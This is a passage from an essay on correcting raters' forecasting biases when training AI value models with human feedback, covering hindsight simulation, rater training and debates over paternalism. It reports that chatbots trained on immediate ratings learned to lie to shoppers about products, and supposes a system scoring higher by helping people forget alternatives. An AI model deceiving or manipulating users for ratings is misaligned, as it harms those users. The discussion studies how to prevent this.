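A language model may also share the errors it is supposed to detect. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. The models that Marks and Vollberg tested mostly rated gains more strongly than losses, so they could misjudge whether a person's fear of a loss is exaggerated.

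### Rating after seeing the consequences

If raters predict badly, a developer could wait to collect their feedback until they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, does this with simulated consequences. The paper appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

One concern is that a chatbot can earn good ratings by making people too optimistic. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. If the chatbot falsely tells her that a cheap one does, she buys it and gives the chatbot a high rating before discovering the mistake. Training on ratings like hers would encourage the chatbot to lie again.

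Hindsight simulation changes the order of events:

1. The shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A second language model, called the world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The shopper learns the result and only then judges the service.

In training, a language model also played the shopper, comparing two shops each time. Liang and colleagues trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. They scored the benefit to the shopper as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks what she needs. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the best deal scores 1.

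With immediate ratings, a chatbot based on the language model Llama-2-7B achieved an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit to shoppers was −0.71. When shoppers gave their ratings after learning about the product they had bought, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the benefit rose to 0.18. In an earlier version of *RLHS*, the benefit was slightly higher, at 0.24, when shoppers learned about every product before rating.

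Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants received a requirement for a product, asked a chatbot for information, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
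| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots earned almost the same rating at first, so immediate feedback from these people would not have shown which one served them better. Satisfaction with the hindsight-trained chatbot hardly changed once people knew the result (second row), so there is no sign that shoppers generally exaggerated how pleased they would be. The drop for the other chatbot seems to come from false information, which suggests that hindsight removed this kind of error.

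### What hindsight leaves uncorrected

Liang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how much of the future a rater needs to see. Suppose she sees N steps of consequences for each of two options. Her chance of choosing A over B then lies between logistic(β(gap − e)) and logistic(β(gap + e)). The gap is the difference in total reward, and e is the most that the unseen remainder could add or subtract:

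e = γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, e is 18 when she sees no consequences, 2.2 when she sees 20 steps of them, and 0.09 when she sees 50.

The theorem bounds the error from the part of the future that the rater does not see. It assumes that she judges what she does see correctly, and the earlier version of the paper states that people "can accurately estimate all rewards received so far". This assumption is reasonable for the television, because the researchers gave each shopper a requirement and then told her whether the product met it.

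The assumption fails for dialysis because a simulated year on dialysis is still only a description. The rater learns more about what would happen during the year, but she must still imagine how it would feel. If the year would lower her well-being by 4 points and her k is 2, she will rate it at −8 no matter how many steps she sees.

A simulation based on patients' records could still correct her factual beliefs, such as how many bad days she expects. If it also included how patients said they felt, it would work like the reports from other people that improved forecasts of how much people would enjoy speed dates. Its accuracy would then depend on the source of those reported feelings.

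The experiments show that a world model can be inaccurate and still discourage lying. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small language model as the world model, shoppers' average benefit was 0.12, not much below the 0.18 with a model ten times larger. They explain that the chatbot can't improve the simulated product by exaggerating if the world model doesn't see the conversation. The world model's mistakes therefore give the chatbot no reason to mislead people.

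Correcting forecasts is more demanding. If the simulator portrays every dialysis patient as miserable, every rater will see the same false future, and the reward model will learn from it. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of cause and effect over long periods, and most imagined futures involve such chains.

In one of their failed examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the expensive one and got what she needed, so hindsight gave her no reason to complain. A detailed simulation of one future would have the same weakness, because a rater comparing it with an alternative would still have to guess what the alternative was like, and dialysis patients guessed wrong about a healthy life.

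### Training raters to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change the raters to match the formula, instead of using a bias model to adjust the formula. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had learned beforehand that the vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 at its destination.

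Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare clips by one of two rules, preferring either the clip in which the vehicle earns more points or the one that shows better decisions. They illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is a better result than losing but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way.

Showing people each clip's points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best possible, clearly moved their choices towards the intended rule, with about 40 people in each group. However, developers can only show this information if they already know the true values. Teaching people to do the calculation themselves also worked on the same task, with ten people per group.

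Rewording the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices detectably towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no detectable effect, though with nine people per group the experiment could easily have missed a small one. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third rule detectably shifted choices towards the rule about good decisions instead.

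When people learned a rule on the delivery grid and then applied it to a spaceship game, only the training in counting points still had a detectable effect on their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game tired people out.

Training raters to follow the rule a value model assumes doesn't always improve the model. In the first training experiment, people taught to count points followed that rule more closely than untrained people did, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to good behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem with the rule. A developer who checked only how well the rule predicted raters' choices would have judged the training a success.

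Forecasts also pose a larger obstacle, because nobody can tell a rater what dialysis would be worth to her, whereas the researchers told participants what a coin was worth. Training could instead make sure that raters answer the intended question, for example by having them practise rating an average day a year after a change rather than the day they hear about it. This would directly address the misreading that Levine and colleagues found.

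### What raters believe about the system

How people rate a possible future also depends on what they expect an AI system to do in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. A car that learns from her preference but drives imperfectly may go off the cliff.

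Their preference model assumes that a rater judges each action by how well she expects the system to behave afterwards. They also prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If her estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate she would make under the belief that leads to the best trained system, the system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward. For example, the limit is 5 when δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The proof assumes ratings without random error and a system that stores a separate choice for every situation, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks.

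Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters judging a system on a grid with cliffs, with right or wrong beliefs about how often it moved at random. When the system moved at random half the time, it earned −7.36 on average if the raters knew this and −8.45 if they assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was 10%, where the system earned 3.11 when raters assumed perfect control and 1.47 when they knew the truth, so correcting a belief doesn't guarantee a better system.

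To test whether beliefs affect real ratings, they recruited 259 people and, after attention checks, kept 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a video of a car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video.

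A value model could easily misclassify a belief of this kind as an exaggerated feeling. Suppose a rater gives a low score to a future in which an AI system manages her medical care. She may be overestimating how much she would miss her doctor, or she may expect the system to make dangerous mistakes. Dividing her score by k would be reasonable in the first case, but in the second it would discount a warning that might be correct. The developer could find out which case applies by asking her separately how well she expects the system to work.

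Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the system really behaves, with examples of its failures as well as its successes. They regard a selection that hides failures as manipulation. The same standard should apply to recordings of patients, such as those in the arthritis interviews.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to train a value model to correct impact bias or projection bias. Related work deals with other errors or only proposes remedies. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to detect biased labels by estimating how feedback affects a reward model's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists short-sightedness among the biases that could affect raters. It mentions "inverting" a model of human behaviour as one remedy, and learning a model of the relevant biases as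 a more ambitious one, but doesn't test either on forecasts.

All the experiments above had a known standard of correctness before training, such as the unbiased answer to a question, a required feature or the points on a grid. Researchers studying forecasts would have to collect their standard afterwards, by asking raters how they felt about events they had compared in advance. They could train one reward model on the raw comparisons, a second on the same comparisons after a judge had down-weighted those that seemed biased, and a third using a bias model whose k or α was estimated from other people's data. Testing all three against the later reports would show whether inverting a forecasting error works better than down-weighting the ratings that seem to contain it.

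## The risk of overriding values that were not mistakes

Comparing corrected ratings with raters' later reports would show which correction method best predicts how raters will feel. But a correction that predicts their feelings well could still steer the value model away from what they want. Better measurement can fix a correction that is too large or too small, but measuring raters' feelings can't reveal whether a correction has removed something they care about.

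### A correction of the wrong size

Suppose a developer believes that people exaggerate by a factor of 1.5 and divides every rating by 1.5. The table shows how this affects the rating of a house move that would really add 10 points to someone's life.

| True k | Her rating | Corrected rating | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.7 | none | 33% too low |
| 1.2 | 12 | 8 | 20% too high | 20% too low |
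| 1.5 | 15 | 10 | 50% too high | none |
| 2 | 20 | 13.3 | 100% too high | 33% too high |

If her k is 1.5, the correction is exact. If it is 1.2, the correction replaces an overestimate with an equally large underestimate. If she forecasts accurately, the correction undervalues the move by a third.

The break-even point follows from comparing the two errors. Let k̂ be the factor the developer assumes. As a share of the true value, her rating is too high by k − 1. The corrected rating is k/k̂ of the true value, so when k is below k̂ it is too low by 1 − k/k̂. The errors are equal when:

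k − 1 = 1 − k/k̂, which gives k = 2k̂/(k̂ + 1)

A correction that assumes a factor of 1.5 helps people whose k is above 1.2 and harms people whose k is below it. This break-even point rises to 1.33 for an assumed factor of 2 and to 1.6 for a factor of 4.

Applying the same correction to every rater can reduce the average error while harming the best forecasters. Suppose half the raters overestimate by a factor of two (k = 2) and the other half are accurate (k = 1). Dividing everyone's values by 1.5 lowers the average error from 50% to 33%, but the accurate half go from no error to 33% because the correction is based partly on other people's mistakes.

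Rizzo and Whitman (2009) argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* that officials who want to correct people's decisions don't know enough to do it well. They would need to know people's true preferences, the size of each bias, how the biases interact, what people already do to counter them, how people's habits will change once they get help, and how much all of this varies from person to person. A developer who corrects ratings for bias needs the same knowledge.

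For example, a rater who has read about adaptation may already have halved her first guess of −6 to an accurate −3. If the developer halves it again, the result is −1.5. A rater who learns that the developer halves her negative forecasts may also start doubling them to compensate.

Biases can also cancel out. A woman may think an illness is half as likely as it is and twice as bad. If the true probability is 10% and the true loss is 4 points, the expected loss is 0.4 points. She multiplies 5% by 8 points and also gets 0.4. Correcting only her forecast of how bad the illness would feel lowers her estimate to 0.2, half the correct value.

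Rizzo and Whitman doubt that outsiders know people's preferences better than people do themselves. They cite a study by Joel Waldfogel in which people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts, although the givers were friends and relatives. However, the items were mostly things like sweaters, books and CDs, which the recipients knew how to judge. A healthy person has no such experience of dialysis. In the speed-dating experiment, even a stranger's report predicted a woman's enjoyment better than a profile and photograph did.

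The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that behavioural economics can, or plausibly could, overcome such gaps in knowledge. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, reply that general arguments can't settle the debate without the details. Those details differ a lot between imagined futures. A developer can check forecasts about dialysis against patients' reports, but has no comparable reports from a world without work.

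### A value that looks like an error

A woman gives a rating of −6 to a future in which nobody speaks her native language. People who have lived through a similar change report that their mood is only 1 point lower than before. The developer concludes that her k is 6 and corrects her rating to −1.

She may not have made a mistake. If someone asked her to predict her mood ten years into that future, she might also say −1. She rates the future at −6 because she wants her grandchildren to be able to read her letters, and she would want this however cheerful she felt.

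Asking her to forecast her mood separately from rating the future would help show how much of the rating comes from a forecasting error. If she correctly predicts a mood of −1 and still rates the future at −6, the gap isn't a forecasting error. If she predicts −3 and the true figure is −1, she has exaggerated the effect on her mood by 2 points, and the developer could raise her rating from −6 to −4. Dividing the whole rating by 3 would instead give −2, because it would also shrink her concern for the language. The 2-point correction assumes that a point of mood counts as a point in her rating, and that mood and her other concerns add up.

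Sayette and colleagues asked smokers to name the smallest payment they would accept to put off smoking for five more minutes at a later session, when they would have gone at least 12 hours without nicotine. Some had smoked as usual before naming their price, and others had already gone without for 12 hours. Those who had smoked asked for less, and they changed their price more when the craving came. The researchers concluded that these smokers had underestimated how much they would value a cigarette.

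Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, point out that in the same experiment, the smokers who had just smoked were not significantly worse at predicting how strong their later urge would be. They may have foreseen the craving and chosen not to base their price on it. This reading is plausible but not certain, since the experiment could have missed a real difference. Someone can also correctly predict a strong urge without appreciating how hard it will be to resist.

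### Which moment's preferences count

Krügel and Uhl object that economists side with either a person's plan or their later choice, depending on which bias they think they see. If someone plans to eat an apple and later takes a chocolate bar, an economist who diagnoses present bias treats the later choice as a lapse, while one who diagnoses projection bias treats the plan as a bad forecast. In most real cases an outsider can't tell which diagnosis is right, so the economist can justify almost any intervention by picking the label that discredits the choice she dislikes. In an earlier version of the article, *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict* (2021), they call the word "bias" a weapon against people's right to run their own lives.

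A person's preferences at different times may conflict without either set being the true one. An office worker who is full may order an apple for the afternoon because she knows she will be hungry and want chocolate, and she wants to stop herself from having it. Researchers could test for this by offering to make her order binding. She would refuse if she only wanted to please her later self, and accept if she wanted to overrule it. Neither Sayette and colleagues nor Read and van Leeuwen made this offer.

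A bet can show whether someone failed to predict her future hunger or foresaw it and disapproved of it. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes asking someone to attach a small payment to one of two future meals, an appetiser or a main course. She gets the money only if she later picks that meal, and the payment is too small to affect her choice. Suppose she bets on the appetiser when full and on the main course when hungry, but always chooses according to her hunger at mealtime. She loses money because she holds a false belief about herself. If she had foreseen her hunger and merely disapproved of it, she would have bet on the main course and taken the money.

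The method is less clear-cut when chance events also affect the later choice. She might then bet on the appetiser to give herself a reason to choose it. Kőszegi and Rabin report finding no way to measure beliefs about self-control in such cases.

Even proof that someone mispredicted their own choice doesn't show which choice to respect. In another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose this before labour, but asks for anaesthetic during it. Her prediction was wrong, but the best policy depends on why. If she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, her later choice is better for her. If she had a considered wish and the pain broke her resolve, it is best to hold her to the earlier choice. Kőszegi and Rabin think that economists can often tell such explanations apart by looking at other behaviour, as they do with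 any competing theories.

Krügel and Uhl also doubt that projection bias can persist in everyday life. Someone who keeps ordering salad for lunch and wishing she had ordered meat should eventually notice. If she orders salad again, she is probably disagreeing with her later self rather than misjudging what she will want. There is some evidence against this view. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues, similar to the earlier buprenorphine study. Long-time heroin addicts offered less for a future dose when they weren't craving it, although they had been through the same situation many times. But an addict who isn't craving the drug might also disapprove of it, so this experiment doesn't rule out a conflict between present and later selves either.

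Krügel and Uhl's objection is weakest for the ratings that matter most here. They accept that people may mispredict experiences that come once or twice in a lifetime, because people lack practice with them. A rater who judges a future unlike any life so far has had no chance to learn from disappointment. She could be making a forecasting error and expressing a value in the same answer.

### Whether there is a true preference to recover

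Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences, which biases can hide. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the same assumption in economics. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, and supposes that an economist can recover the agent's wishes by removing the shell's distortions. But psychology has to explain rational choices too, and the thinking left after removing someone's errors may not produce a complete set of preferences.

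In one thought experiment, a man called Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Suppose Joe gained unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control but kept the same feelings. He would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit was, but he might still have no decisive reason to prefer either. He would then make no error of reasoning by taking whichever was at the front, and there would be no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist to find.

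Infante and colleagues apply this to the snack experiment, in which people chose inconsistently between an apple and a chocolate bar. The inconsistency doesn't show which choice was right.

They make an exception for cases with an objective ranking. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. Similarly, a rater can be wrong about how many bad days dialysis brings, or about the mood she will report in a year. But how much a good mood should count against the loss of a language is more like Joe's choice. Critics and defenders both call such corrections *preference purification*, and *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) notes that there is no explicit consensus on what the purified preferences are supposed to be.

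In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) work only with people's choices instead of searching for hidden preferences. Their rule ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a rater chooses a village over a city on Mondays and the city over the village on Fridays, but always chooses either one over a remote outpost. The day shouldn't matter, so the rule puts the outpost last and leaves the village and the city unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings never form cycles, and that no other rule can settle more comparisons without overruling some of the person's choices.

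They do allow an analyst to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for instance because she wrongly forecast the consequences. They call a choice a mistake if she misunderstood her options when she made it and chooses differently when she understands them. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. An analyst can recognize this mistake without a theory of the visitors' deeper wishes, because the same visitors wait when they notice the car.

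This definition works well for both of the difficult raters. A healthy woman who rates dialysis as terrible made a mistake if she changes her answer after learning how patients spend their days. The woman who rates losing her language at −6 did not make a mistake, because she already knows that she would adapt and still gives that rating.

The definition gives less guidance when nobody can remove the misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel accept that for some people, such as those with dementia, almost every choice may be suspect. An analyst can then substitute the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound. A developer who replaced healthy people's ratings of dialysis with patients' ratings would be doing something similar and would have to defend treating healthy adults as unfit to judge. For a future that nobody has experienced, the developer would have no suitable ratings to substitute.

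### Patients, the public and adaptation to bad conditions

Health services face a practical version of this problem. Many compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of life counts for less if the person is ill, and someone has to decide how much less. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has patients describe their health and then uses the general public's valuations of those descriptions.

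Using patients' values instead of the public's does not always favour patients. In the 1978 study, healthy people valued a year on dialysis at 0.39 of a healthy year, and patients valued it at 0.56. Keeping a dialysis patient alive for ten more years is therefore worth 3.9 healthy years on the public's values and 5.6 on patients' values, while sparing someone ten years of dialysis is worth 6.1 and 4.4 respectively. Correcting the public's forecasts strengthens the case for prolonging patients' lives but weakens the case for preventing the illness. A value model that scored both kinds of outcome would have the same trade-off.

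Some people favor using the public's values because the public pays for the service and anyone might one day need it. Others favor patients' values because patients know what the illness is like. Both groups make mistakes. The dialysis patients, for example, overestimated how good they would feel if they had never been ill. A compromise is to inform members of the public and then let them decide, as the researchers did when they played recordings of arthritis patients. This corrects factual mistakes but still lets people decide how much pain or lost independence should count.

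Adaptation makes patients' reports harder to interpret. A person may feel better because she has learned new skills and found new interests, or because she has stopped hoping for things she used to want. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people in lasting poverty may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is a poor measure of what they lack.

In a hypothetical society that forbids people to leave their home town, outsiders predict that they would rate life there at 3 out of 10, while residents, who have got used to the ban, report 7. A developer who treats this gap as impact bias would teach the value model that the ban does little harm. An AI system trained on that model could then favour restrictions that people get used to, and might even score higher by helping people forget the alternative.

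*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats two issues as central to alignment: whose perspective should count when preferences change, and the risk of paternalism in deciding. Neither the earlier nor the later perspective is always the better guide. Someone who dreads a move and later loves her new town was probably wrong at first, but if she loves it because she is no longer allowed to read about other towns, she may have been right.

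One useful check is whether people who have adapted to their situation would still leave it if they could. Many dialysis patients accept major surgery to get a new kidney, although the patients who reported their moods on handheld computers were nearly as happy as healthy people. Their moods don't reflect everything they want. The check fails for the people Sen's argument is about, who have adapted so completely that they no longer want to leave.

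### The case for correcting

A developer who leaves ratings alone still assumes that k is 1 and α is 0 for every rater and every future. For dialysis, both measures gave a k above 1, so a modest correction has better support than none if quality of life or mood is the standard.

Kőszegi and Rabin argue similarly in economics that even if people never made mistakes, their choices alone wouldn't show what is good for them. Someone who always shares when she has the chance may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody asked. Economists who judge welfare by choices alone are therefore making an assumption that those choices can't confirm. Kőszegi and Rabin add that refusing to study mistakes, for fear of the policies that might follow, is itself paternalistic.

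Uncorrected errors may also push people in a consistent direction. *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility* (2004) argues that people overestimate how much they will gain from income and status, and underestimate the gain from time spent with family and friends or on hobbies. Its analysis of commuting and reported well-being is consistent with this. If the argument is right, a value model trained on raw ratings would tend to recommend a bigger house over a shorter commute, and give that advice to millions of people.

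There is good evidence that people sometimes want help against their own errors. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who is paid in cash and drinks much of his wages away on the way home. If he starts taking another route, or asks his employer to pay him straight into his bank account, he shows that he wants to stop, but they would not conclude from the drinking alone that he has a problem. Horter and colleagues cite earlier work in which people, under some circumstances, preferred a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. Both examples support helping people do what they already want to do more than they support changing a rating that the rater would defend.

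Horter and colleagues cite long-running experiments on bias. They also argue that people rely on mental shortcuts because they are short of time, and that this reason doesn't apply to a language model. If a model learns the shortcuts anyway, its users may accept its biased answers with little questioning.

A chatbot that has learned healthy people's fears of dialysis could pass them on to a patient who is deciding whether to start treatment. But users would accept a mistaken correction just as readily. If the developer wrongly decided that people exaggerate the harm of losing a language, the chatbot would reassure everyone who asked about it.

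A good bias model could also help someone exploit people's errors. *Steering Fallible Consumers*, by Botond Kőszegi and two co-authors, analyses online intermediaries that direct customers towards products they are likely to buy. According to the summary on Kőszegi's home page, steering typically harms a customer, sometimes severely, when the intermediary has good information about her mistakes. A company that knew each user's k and α could use them to correct her forecasts or to sell her things she would soon regret buying.

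### Who decides on the correction

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may, for the sake of a user's long-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants. It also asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. It concludes that such questions have no purely technical answers.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that alignment can subject people to standards they don't hold, as when a system refuses to use gendered language in a user's email. If this is coercion, the people who set the standards are responsible, and the system is only their tool. Whether it is coercion depends on the relationship between users and the system and on certain background conditions.

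A correction for forecasting errors also imposes a standard, but users are less likely to notice it than a refused request. For example, a chatbot might cut the weight of a user's fear of losing her language to a sixth, then recommend that she move abroad, without her knowing about the change. The developer should therefore at least publish what the correction assumes and which possible futures it affects.

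### Asking raters to approve the correction

A developer could show each rater the proposed change and ask whether she accepts it. For example, the developer could write, "You rated life on dialysis at −8. Patients' reports suggest −4. Would you like to change your answer?" The woman who cares about her language could then explain that she had already allowed for getting used to the loss.

Bernheim and Rangel give a reason not to treat a rater's approval or rejection of a correction as final. Asking someone to choose between two of her own choices just adds a third choice, which also needs a justification. A healthy rater who approves or rejects a correction about life on dialysis still hasn't lived on it. Asking her to review that decision would raise the same question, as would every further review.

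A rater's reasons can be more useful than her rating. Bernheim and Rangel accept a person's statement that she overlooked or misunderstood something as grounds for setting her choice aside. If the rater says "I didn't know patients could still travel", the developer has found a factual mistake, but if she says "I know, and I'd still hate to depend on a machine", the developer should leave that part of her rating alone.

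Approval is also easy to give. Rizzo and Whitman point out that saying "I want to save more" is much easier than saving, so it is weak evidence of what someone is willing to give up. Raters may accept a correction because it looks official, or reject it because people tend to distrust other people's reports. The developer could test for this by showing some raters a fake correction of the wrong size or in the wrong direction. If they approve it as often as the real one, their approval is weak evidence that the real one is right.

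### Correcting only where several bias models agree

The developer could also keep several bias models and act only on conclusions that all of them support. Suppose a rater scores dialysis at −6, losing her language at −5 and a long commute at −2.

| Bias model | Dialysis | Loss of language | Long commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| She exaggerates nothing | −6 | −5 | −2 |
| She doubles the harm of illness | −3 | −5 | −2 |
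| She doubles the harm of illness and of losing her language | −3 | −2.5 | −2 |

All three models rank the commute as the least bad option, so the value model can rely on that result. Their rankings differ on whether dialysis is worse than losing the language. An AI system that had to choose between those two should ask her for more information or leave the decision to her.

Under this safeguard, if one of the models assumes that the rater exaggerates nothing, the others can make her ranking less certain but can never reverse it, because a reversal would contradict that model. The result is close to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which never overrules a choice. To correct a wrong ranking, the developer must first rule out the possibility that the rater is right, using evidence such as a bet she lost or a change of mind after she learned the facts.

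Requiring agreement across the plausible values of k allows more correction to the size of a single score. If the developer is confident that k lies between 1.2 and 2, dividing by 1.2 brings the score closer to the truth whatever k is. Dividing by 1.6, the middle of the range, helps only if k is above about 1.23, so it does slightly more harm than good if k is 1.2. The cautious correction leaves much of the exaggeration in place if k is 2, but it does less damage to a forecast that was already accurate. For someone with a k of 1, dividing by 1.2 undervalues the future by a sixth, while dividing by 1.6 undervalues it by more than a third.

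Agreement among the models is weak evidence if they all share the same flaw. Ten models with different values of k will agree that the woman exaggerates the loss of her language if they all use later mood as the standard. The set should therefore include models with different standards for a good life. For example, one could use later mood, another what people say about their lives as a whole, and another what raters choose once they know the facts. Such a set will leave more comparisons undecided, and a developer may be tempted to drop whichever standard produces the most disagreement.

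Rizzo and Whitman suggest finding out whether people want a particular kind of help by offering it and seeing who takes it. A developer could keep the raw ratings alongside the corrected ones and let users choose which the system's advice should follow. A man might ask for advice that allows for adaptation when deciding whether to start dialysis, but not when deciding whether to move to a country where nobody speaks his language.
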